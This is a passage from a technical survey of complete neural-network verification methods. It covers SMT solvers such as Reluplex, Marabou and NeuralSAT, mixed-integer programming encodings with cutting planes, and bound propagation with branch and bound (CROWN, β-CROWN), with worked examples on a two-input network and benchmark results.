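Each split narrows the ranges of other variables, which often shows that other ReLUs must be always on or always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was frequently enough to settle the rest. Reluplex can also jump back over several splits when it finds that an earlier one caused the contradiction. However, Duong and colleagues point out that its way of splitting gives up the benefits of clause learning.

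### The ACAS Xu test

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had first stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The networks that could replace the table take up less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests do not amount to a proof.

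The table shows how long Reluplex took on the ten original properties. The times leave out the runs that hit the time limit.

| Property | Outcome | Total time | Average per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 42 proved | 7.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 1 proved | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
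| 6 | 1 proved | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 timed out | – | – |
| 8 | 1 violated | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 proved | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 proved | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours |

The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex skipped most of the theoretical search. For Property 6, it made about 550,000 splits, nested at most 50 deep, in a network with 300 ReLUs.

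The two violated properties called for different responses. Property 8 requires that, for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the fault was in the property. The researchers later judged the violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

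Proof time depended on the size of the input set as well as on the network. In a separate robustness test, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that one network's advice stays the same within a distance of 0.01 of a certain input. Proving this for a distance of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

Tools have since become much faster. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per property. These instances include the ones on which Reluplex had timed out. Hardware accounts for some of the difference, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor (GPU).

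### Marabou 2.0

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, started as a reimplementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that keeps the case-by-case search but replaces most of the computation within each case.

Marabou now tries to reduce the total error across all ReLUs to zero, rather than repairing them one at a time. It works on a relaxation that lets each ReLU's output be somewhat larger than it should be, and the excess is that ReLU's error. On the two-input network, the relaxation allows y = 2.5, but the true output never exceeds 2, so the total error is always at least 0.5. A total above zero does not by itself prove "unsat", because the minimisation is partly random and may have missed a better point, so Marabou then splits the ReLU that appears to affect the total most.

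It also runs bound propagation each time it enters a new case, carrying ranges of values through the network layer by layer. This can settle ReLUs before the slower arithmetic starts. Splitting also became faster. A split used to add equations, which forced the simplex engine to rebuild its table, but now it only changes the limits on a variable. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the engine's running time by more than half.

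Marabou can divide a query among several processor cores, and it handles more than ten kinds of nonlinear function. Version 2.0 still lacked full clause learning, though its developers had reorganised how the tool saves and restores its state partly so that they could add it.

### NeuralSAT

Duong and colleagues took the opposite approach with NeuralSAT, keeping clause learning and restarts from SAT solving but building a new theory solver around bounds that are fast to compute.

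NeuralSAT has one true/false variable per ReLU. After each guess, it solves a linear program to check whether the constraints fixed so far contradict each other, ignoring undecided ReLUs. If they don't, bound propagation computes a range for the output. If the range contains no violation, the solver closes the case and learns a clause. On the two-input network, this leads to the same three conflicts as before.

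The bounds can also determine the states of neurons the SAT solver hasn't reached yet. In an example from the paper, x1 lies between −1 and 1, x2 lies between −2 and 2, and the solver has established that one neuron is on, which means x1 + x2 > 1. Another neuron has the input −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. Under these constraints, that input is at least 0.5, so the second neuron must also be on and the solver doesn't need to try both states.

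NeuralSAT restarts after trying too many cases (e.g. 300) or running for too long (e.g. 50 seconds). It then picks neurons in a different order but keeps all its learned clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little for a verifier without clause learning, because it would keep nothing from the earlier attempt.

### How much the learned clauses save

The best-known figure comes from Duong and colleagues, who found that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a hard benchmark. The gain is large, but it doesn't show how much clause learning contributed on its own. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed Marabou, but the two tools differ in so many other ways that this is little evidence about the effect of clause learning.

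Shorter clauses exclude more cases but take more computation to find. A clause built from every current guess is easy to produce, but it excludes only the case just closed. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which adds clause learning to Marabou, solves additional linear programs to find which guesses caused the dead end. It learns clauses in a separate thread and analyzes only the most recent dead end, so that this work doesn't delay the search.

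*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) suggested a source that takes less computation, the proof that the case is impossible. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built a verifier on this idea by joining Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. When linear constraints contradict each other, it is always possible to multiply each one by some weight and add the results to get a plainly false statement. With both ReLUs on in the two-input network, the contradictory constraints are y > 2.5, y = 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 1. Doubling the last one and adding all three gives 2.5 < 2.

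Constraints with a weight of zero played no part in the contradiction, so PICID examines only the others. If a constraint came from a guess, PICID adds that guess to the clause. If it came from an earlier deduction, PICID traces the deduction back in the same way. PICID leaves out any guess it doesn't reach. The solver has to compute the weights anyway, so most of the explanation requires no extra computation.

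PICID significantly outperformed a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. Isac and colleagues ran PICID with and without parallel workers to separate the effect of parallelism from that of clause learning. Even with one worker, though, clause learning isn't the only difference, because PICID also takes part of its rule for choosing the next neuron from SAT solvers. None of these experiments turns off only clause learning, so the 53% doesn't isolate its effect.

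Learning from conflicts doesn't help on easy problems, because a solver that settles a property without searching has no conflicts to learn from. SuperSimple, the minimal tool in the 2026 competition, never splits a case, and it still proved 544 properties in the main track.

### Where case-by-case solvers fit

The best reason to choose SAT and SMT solvers is that they accept properties with almost any logical structure. SAT solvers handle "or", "if" and "unless" natively, and a user can combine these connectives with linear constraints on any part of the network. One team used Marabou to study Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. They wanted to verify that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Decima is a graph neural network, which is hard to express in the standard file format, so the team wrote it out as constraints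 by hand. Marabou proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and found violations in some.

These solvers can also produce an explanation of why a case is impossible, which can serve as a clause, part of a proof certificate, or a fact to reuse later. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou, and PICID writes certificates in a format that SMT solvers share. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses for stricter queries about the same network.

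The objection to exact arithmetic is mainly that it is slow. It is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, according to Katz and colleagues, and a large network can require millions of simplex steps. Reluplex therefore used floating point and checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps. Its developers acknowledged that the checks increased their confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

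These solvers can also fail on small networks. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) tested Marabou 2.0 on a classifier of handwritten digits that had only 500 ReLUs and was not trained to be easy to verify. Marabou proved robustness for 28% of the images with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN, which relies on bound propagation, proved it for 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The test did not include NeuralSAT or PICID, which use clause learning, so the lack of clause learning may explain at least part of this gap.

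The harder problem is that clause learning is sequential. Each conflict is meant to guide the next guess, but a GPU is fastest when it works on thousands of cases at once, before any of them has produced a clause. Splitting the work among processor cores has a milder form of the same problem. PICID gives every subproblem its own SAT solver, and DeepCDCL keeps a shared pool of clauses so that one solver can use clauses learned by another.

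NeuralSAT combines the two approaches by running on a GPU and learning clauses. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it came second of seven tools in 2025. It came fourth of thirteen in 2026. On ACAS Xu, it proved all 139 properties that hold and missed only three counterexamples. It falls further behind α,β-CROWN on larger networks. On two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, NeuralSAT proved 104 of 200 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

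## Verifying a network as an optimisation problem: mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver computes how close a network comes to breaking a property, whereas SAT and SMT solvers look for an input that breaks it. To verify local robustness around a given image, the solver takes each rival class j in turn and maximises f(x)_j − f(x)_c, the rival's score minus the score of the network's own class c, over all the allowed images. If every maximum is negative, the network is robust around the given image, and the largest maximum's distance from zero is the margin.

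### The big-M encoding

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, but a ReLU needs an "or". A variable d that must be 0 or 1 can supply it. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the ReLU with four constraints:

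h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·d
h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l. If d = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h must equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which also has no effect. So d = 0 describes exactly the "off" case and d = 1 the "on" case. The name "big-M" comes from the large constant M that many versions use in place of u and −l.

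The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but it allows h to be too large. The last two constraints together now permit any h up to

u·(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2, u = 2 and z = 1, h can reach 1.5 (at d = 0.75), although ReLU(1) is 1.

Both ReLUs in the two-input network have these bounds. The relaxation therefore allows y to reach (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2, which simplifies to x1 + 2 and has a maximum of 3. This bound is too high to prove that y is at most 2.5, so the solver branches on the binary variables.

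| Case | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| d1 and d2 both fractional | 3 |
| d1 = 0, d2 fractional | 2 |
| d1 = 1, d2 fractional | 3 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 0 | 2 |
| d1 = 1, d2 = 1 | 2 |

No remaining case allows more than 2, and the network reaches 2, so 2 is the exact maximum. The solver also keeps the largest output it has found on a real input. If it had stopped after the first split, it could still have reported that the maximum lies between 2 and 3.

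### Why the bounds decide the running time

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but loose bounds weaken the relaxation. With bounds of −10 and 10 on both z1 and z2, the relaxed maximum for the two-input network would be 11 instead of 3. Tight bounds can also remove binary variables, because a neuron needs no d if its bounds show that it is stable (u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0).

Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, computes the bounds in stages. It first uses interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose. Only if a neuron still looks unstable does it solve linear programs for tighter bounds. (The next section covers faster ways to get good bounds.)

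Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the bounds matter on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image on average when they computed bounds only for images near the given one. When they computed bounds for all possible images, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it rose to 4,598 seconds. Most of that time went into computing the bounds, since loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in every later layer.

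The number of unstable neurons predicts running time much better than network size does. These figures are averages per image for four of the paper's digit classifiers, with a limit of 1,200 seconds on each solve.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained the same way | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
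| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained with a different robustness method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. It has nearly as many unstable neurons as the largest, and the bounds never ruled out any rival class in advance. For the largest network, they ruled out about seven of the nine.

MIPVerify was run on an image classifier with 107,496 units and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images. But the classifier got 73% of its unperturbed test images wrong, so this result is weaker evidence about useful networks than the classifier's size suggests.

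### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes some of the false points in the relaxation without excluding anything the network can do. Cuts can tighten the big-M encoding because it uses only the sum z, not the separate inputs that make it up.

In the two-input network, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) cannot exceed 1 + x2, and ReLU(x1 − x2) cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding these two cuts gives y ≤ 2. The relaxation now yields the exact maximum, so the solver doesn't have to branch.

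Cuts matter more for neurons with more inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ReLU neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows n/2. The paper derives a family of cuts that makes the relaxation of a single ReLU as tight as any linear relaxation can be. There is one cut for every subset of the inputs, or 2ⁿ in total, which is too many to list, but the solver needs only the cuts that its current solution violates. Each cut is a sum with two possible terms per input, so the solver can find the most violated cut by choosing the smaller term for each input.

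Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on 100 robustness problems for a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, using the commercial solver Gurobi with a 30-minute limit.

| Cuts | Average time | Average gap left between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 s (every run timed out) | 125.6% |
| Gurobi's general-purpose cuts | 1,233 s | 6.0% |
| The new ReLU cuts | 174 s | 0.5% |

They then retrained the network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The share of stable ReLUs rose from 28% to 73%, and the average time with the new cuts fell to 9 seconds. Accuracy also rose, from 97.2% to 98.0%. For a team that can retrain its network, this may help more than a better solver.

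### Making only some neurons binary

Retraining is not always possible, and a full MILP encoding can fail on ordinary networks even when they are small. On the 500-ReLU digit classifier from the previous section, Liao and colleagues found that full MILP proved robustness for 40% of images, the same share as α,β-CROWN, but took about six times as long.

Their alternative, partial MILP, requires d to be a whole number for a few selected neurons and lets it be fractional for the rest. The result is still sound, because allowing fractional values only adds false behaviours. To recover some of the lost precision, the method goes through the network layer by layer, solving a small MILP to bound each neuron. Tighter bounds in one layer improve the relaxation in the next. For the 500-ReLU network, it uses binary variables for at least 48 neurons when bounding the second layer, but for only about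 six when bounding the fifth.

The method depends on choosing the right neurons to make binary. Liao and colleagues first solve the problem with every d fractional, then compare each h in the solution with the true ReLU of its z. If a neuron feeds the output directly, its score is this error multiplied by its weight in the output. For neurons further back, the method estimates how the error carries forward. In the two-input network, one relaxed solution has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and both ReLUs output 1.5 instead of 1, so each scores 0.5. Liao and colleagues prove that the score is never less than the improvement from making that one neuron binary, so a neuron that scores zero can stay fractional. In a test on one image, their scoring needed 4 binaries to match the precision that an older rule reached with 24.

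The complete tool, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial MILP on the images still undecided. The table shows the share of images each tool left undecided and its average time per image.

| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 5 layers of 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 8% (71 s) |
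| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | 10% (402 s) |
| Colour images, convolutional | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | 11% (417 s) |

Liao and colleagues chose these networks because they are hard for branch and bound, so the table doesn't show that Hybrid MILP is better in general. The two methods had also been combined before, in an older variant of α,β-CROWN that uses full MILP to tighten the early bounds. That variant also left 13% undecided on the first network, in 92 seconds, but it fell behind on the deeper networks and could not handle the last two. The convolutional network has about two million parameters, which is large for MILP but far smaller than a language model.

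### Halving the binaries in one layer

*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) removes binaries without losing exactness. If the solver is minimising an output and a neuron in the last hidden layer has a positive weight, the solver will make h as small as it can. The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z stop it at exactly ReLU(z), so the neuron needs no binary d. If the solver is maximising the output instead, the same holds for neurons with negative weights. In the two-input network, where both weights are positive, minimising y requires no binaries and maximising it requires two.

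Computing both bounds therefore takes half as many binary variables in the last hidden layer. The saving doesn't extend to earlier layers, because increasing a neuron's value there may raise the quantity being bounded through one later neuron and lower it through another. Xu and colleagues get around this by bounding one layer at a time, as Liao and colleagues do, so that each hidden layer is in turn the last.

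The encoding alone brought a modest gain, cutting the average time of completed runs on ten small networks by 10% to 34%. Across six digit classifiers with 100 images each, the full tool, LayerABS, timed out on 98 of the 600 problems, while MIPVerify timed out on 187. But when Xu and colleagues ran LayerABS with the ordinary encoding, it timed out on only 105. Most of the improvement over MIPVerify therefore comes from other parts of LayerABS, such as its layer-by-layer bounds and approximations, and little comes from having fewer binary variables.

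### What an exact optimum is worth

An exact optimum gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Tjeng and colleagues used MILP to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. On some of their small networks, faster approximate methods could guarantee correct answers only for changes less than half that size. They also showed that small changes could fool a digit classifier on exactly 4.38% of test images. A strong attack had found failures on only 4.11%, so testing alone would have made the network look slightly safer than it is.

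A MILP solver that runs out of time still returns an upper and a lower bound, and the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a gap without MILP. It gets one bound from bound propagation and the other from a nonlinear optimiser that searches for bad inputs. In the paper's tests, the optimiser's running time grew polynomially, while MILP's grew exponentially with the number of binary variables. But unlike a MILP solver, the optimiser can't prove that no input is worse than the one it found.

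MILP also makes it easy to add conditions on the input. If two sensor readings can't differ by more than 5, the user can add that as a pair of linear constraints. To allow at most three pixels of an image to change, the user can give each pixel a binary variable that is 1 if the pixel changes and require these variables to sum to at most 3.

### Where the search breaks down

A constraint that is easy to write can still be very hard to solve. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, tested this few-pixel property, in which up to three, four, five or six pixels may change to any value. Plain MILP with Gurobi verified none of the convolutional instances. Their tool, FocusBranch, which splits the problem by which pixels may change, verified 1,200 of the 1,372 with no known counterexample. The gap was much smaller on fully connected networks, where MILP verified 1,245 instances and FocusBranch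 verified 1,599.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary robustness, where every pixel may change but only slightly. It also doesn't justify abandoning MILP, since FocusBranch calls a MILP solver for the cases it can't split any further, when the pixels are fixed and the remaining problem is much smaller.

MILP is also at a disadvantage on hardware. In Liao and colleagues' tests, partial MILP ran on 20 processor threads, while α,β-CROWN used more than 4,096 on a GPU. A MILP solver that ran its linear programs on a GPU would finish each step sooner, but it would still have the same number of cases to check. When there are too many cases, extra speed can make little difference. On Xu and colleagues' 600 problems, β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, timed out 291 times on a CPU and just as often on a GPU. Those networks were small, and a GPU should help more on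 large ones. Even so, GPU solvers are more likely to extend the reach of partial MILP, which solves many small problems that can run in parallel, than to make the full encoding practical.

Commercial solvers also compute with rounded numbers and accept a d that is only very close to 0 or 1, so a proof with a very thin margin may be wrong. Licensing can also restrict who can run a verifier. Liao and colleagues could not test GCP-CROWN, which adds general cutting planes to bound propagation, because they had no access to CPLEX, the IBM solver it requires. Anyone who wants outsiders to repeat a verification should first check that those outsiders can run the solver.

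## Bounding a network's outputs: abstract interpretation with branch and bound

Abstract interpretation can quickly compute the neuron bounds that a MILP solver needs. Most leading network verifiers also use it to bound the network's output, and turn to branch and bound when those bounds are too loose to prove the property.

### Intervals

The simplest method gives each neuron an interval. Suppose a layer computes W·x + b, and every input lies between a lower end l and an upper end u. An output is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper end and each input with a negative weight is at its lower end. The interval rule is therefore

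upper end = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b
lower end = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

In the two-input network, z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is too loose to prove that y is at most 2.5. The true maximum is 2. Intervals miss this because they bound each neuron separately, although z1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and z2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1.

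This loss of precision grows with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, divided a verifier's work between two GPUs in a way that forced it to use intervals for some hidden layers. They compared the resulting bounds with those from CROWN, a more precise method described below. The bounds agreed almost exactly on a two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and by up to 792 on a six-layer network.

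Interval bounds can stay too loose even after every ReLU is fixed as on or off. With both ReLUs on in the two-input network, y equals 2·x1 and cannot exceed 2, but interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4. Splitting the input ranges tightens the bound. If the range of x2 is cut into four equal slices, the interval bound in every slice is exactly 2.5, which proves the property. This is practical for a network with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 pixel values would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

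### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope preserves connections between neurons by writing each one as a linear expression in a shared set of variables, which all range from −1 to 1. Linear layers then lose nothing. An unstable ReLU isn't linear, so the method encloses it between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. For an input z between −2 and 2, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, which gives

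ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, with e between −1 and 1.

Adding the two ReLUs gives y = x1 + 1 + (e1 + e2)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0 because the lower line goes below zero. AI2 and DeepZ, two tools from 2018, introduced zonotopes to network verification.

Star sets also use linear expressions in shared variables, but they allow any linear constraints on those variables. A tool can therefore split a star set exactly where a ReLU switches on and follow both parts through the network. The disadvantage is that finding a neuron's range requires solving a linear program. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV, a tool based on star sets, can use exact analysis to construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, rather than just a single counterexample.

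### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly and CROWN also enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines, but the lines need not be parallel:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the same one that the MILP relaxation produces. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the network's inputs remain. For the two-input network:

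y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
y ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 + (z2 + 2)/2
y ≤ x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, so y is at most 3. If a ReLU has a negative weight in the expression, CROWN uses its lower line instead, because a smaller ReLU output then makes y larger. The method also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it finds by running the same backward pass from that neuron instead of from the output.

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, and α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest bound. To prove that y is never negative, we need a lower bound of at least 0. With both slopes at 1, the bound is y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. Slopes of 1/2 give −1, the same as the zonotope, and slopes of 0 give 0, the exact minimum. Optimisation can stop at any point and still give a sound bound. But it cannot improve the upper bound of 3, which depends only on the upper lines,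 whose slopes are fixed.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines would not help either. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studies methods that replace each ReLU separately with a convex region containing its graph. The tightest such region is a triangle, formed by the upper line and the two pieces of the ReLU itself. The paper proves that no such method, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, can give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. For the two-input network, the linear program's bound is 3.

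Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this best possible bound for a range of image classifiers, and found it only slightly better than a fast approximation. The smallest image changes an attack needed to fool the networks were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the changes the bound could rule out. A weak attack could explain part of that gap, but the relaxation also fell well short of exact MILP answers where these were available.

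The barrier applies only to methods that treat each ReLU as a function of one number, its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by using the separate inputs in that sum, as the MILP cuts in the previous section do. Those cuts lower the bound for the two-input network to 2. Other methods relax several neurons together. Branch and bound instead keeps the simple relaxation and applies it to smaller cases.

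### Splitting into cases

The table shows branch and bound on the two-input network, with linear bounds used in each case. A case is closed once its bound rules out a violation.

| Case | Linear bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ReLU fixed | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| First off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| First on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Both on | 2·x1 | 2 |

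The first split gives a bound of 2 in one case, which proves the property there, and a bound of 3 in the other, which does not. Splitting the second ReLU divides the remaining case into two, each with a bound of 2, so the property holds in all three cases. The barrier still limits the bound within each case, but every split leaves one fewer neuron to approximate. The drawback is that the number of cases can double with each split.

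Each split also restricts the inputs. If the first ReLU is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and a bound that ignores this may be too high. Suppose the bound for this case in a deeper network is 2·x1 + x2. Its maximum over the whole input set is 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, but the first ReLU is on at that point. Earlier tools either enforced the restriction with a slow linear-programming solver or ignored it.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the restriction into the bound. Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this case, subtracting β·(x1 + x2) never lowers the expression for any β ≥ 0, so the result is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, it becomes 2·x1 + x2 − (x1 + x2) = x1, which is at most 1.

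β-CROWN has one β for each split and tunes them by gradient ascent together with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues prove that the best values give the same bound as the linear program, if l and u stay fixed. If a case's splits contradict each other, so that no input satisfies them all, the tool can push the bound down without limit and close the case. Plain CROWN cannot detect every such contradiction, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete.

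The cases share network weights and differ only in their splits and values of α and β, so a GPU can bound thousands of them in one batch of matrix multiplications. The table shows averages for 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a time limit of one hour per property.

| Method | Cases | Time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
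| CROWN on a GPU, without split constraints | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule as the first row | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better splitting rule | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many cases as the linear-programming method in a tenth of the time. The first two rows come from earlier papers, so hardware differences explain part of the gap, but being able to run on a GPU is one of β-CROWN's main advantages.

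Branching has also done better than tighter relaxations. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN or DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 16.0% of images. PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons together, proved it for 51.0%, and β-CROWN with branching proved it for 69.9%. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 84.2%. Not all of the gain came from branching, because on these small networks β-CROWN first used much of its allotted time to compute tighter neuron bounds with a MILP solver. On a residual network, bound propagation alone reached 24.1% and the limit was 24.8%, so branching could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

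### Choosing what to split and where to look

The two splitting rules in the table are BaBSR and filtered smart branching (FSB). BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes the actual bounds for each, and keeps the best. On the classifier in the table, FSB took about half as many cases and half as much time as BaBSR. On a deeper classifier, FSB reduced the average number of cases from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds. A GPU can bound 205 cases almost as quickly as 41, so a better rule probably matters most when the search is long.

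The order in which a tool examines cases matters mainly when the property is false, because the tool can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof must close every case. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, starts with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. It favours those that still fail after many splits and those whose bounds are furthest from proving the property.

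Oliva was up to 80 times faster than the same verifier processing subproblems in first-come, first-served order, but the median speedup was about 2.2 times. The gains came on problems where the property was violated, while proofs took about as long as before. Oliva also solved many more problems than α,β-CROWN, but all the tools ran on an eight-core CPU, without the GPU that α,β-CROWN relies on.

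### Learning from closed cases

In ordinary branch and bound, closing one case does nothing to help with the others. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, change this with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the tool closes the case in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. No violation can then have both off, so with d = 1 for "on" and d = 0 for "off", every violation satisfies

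d1 + d3 ≥ 1.

A SAT solver would record the same fact as the clause "ReLU 1 is on or ReLU 3 is on". Written as a linear inequality, the fact can also tighten the relaxation when neither neuron has been fixed.

However, this cut is useless in the rest of the search. If the tool split ReLU 1 first, every remaining case has either ReLU 1 on or ReLU 3 on, so the inequality already holds. BICCOS therefore removes the splits that contributed least and checks whether the case still closes. If "ReLU 3 is off" is enough to close the case, the cut becomes d3 = 1, which also helps where ReLU 1 is on. Cases with few splits give the most general cuts, so BICCOS examines these first. It also starts several small searches with different splits, because a cut found in one is valid in all of them.

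An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a MILP solver, which may not find any in time on a large network. On two large image benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, GCP-CROWN proved 119 and 134 properties, β-CROWN without cuts proved 119 and 135, and BICCOS proved 125 and 140. BICCOS's advantage was smaller in a later test by an overlapping team, where it proved 121 and 138 and β-CROWN again proved 119 and 135.

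That later test appears in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), which also reuses information from unfinished cases. A linear bound that fails to prove a property for a whole case often proves it for part of the case. The tool can discard that part and compute tighter bounds for the rest.

On the two-input network, this removes the need to split any neuron. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 already proves the property wherever x1 is at most 0.5, so only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remain. Over these inputs, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes 0.8·z + 0.4, and the new bound is

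y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8,

which is at most 2.4.

This version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box and then updates every neuron's bounds. Complete clipping also uses the linear constraints to tighten the bounds of selected neurons directly. The table gives the number of cases and the total time for three benchmarks with few enough inputs to split: lsnc (stability of neural controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems).

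| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 92.4 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

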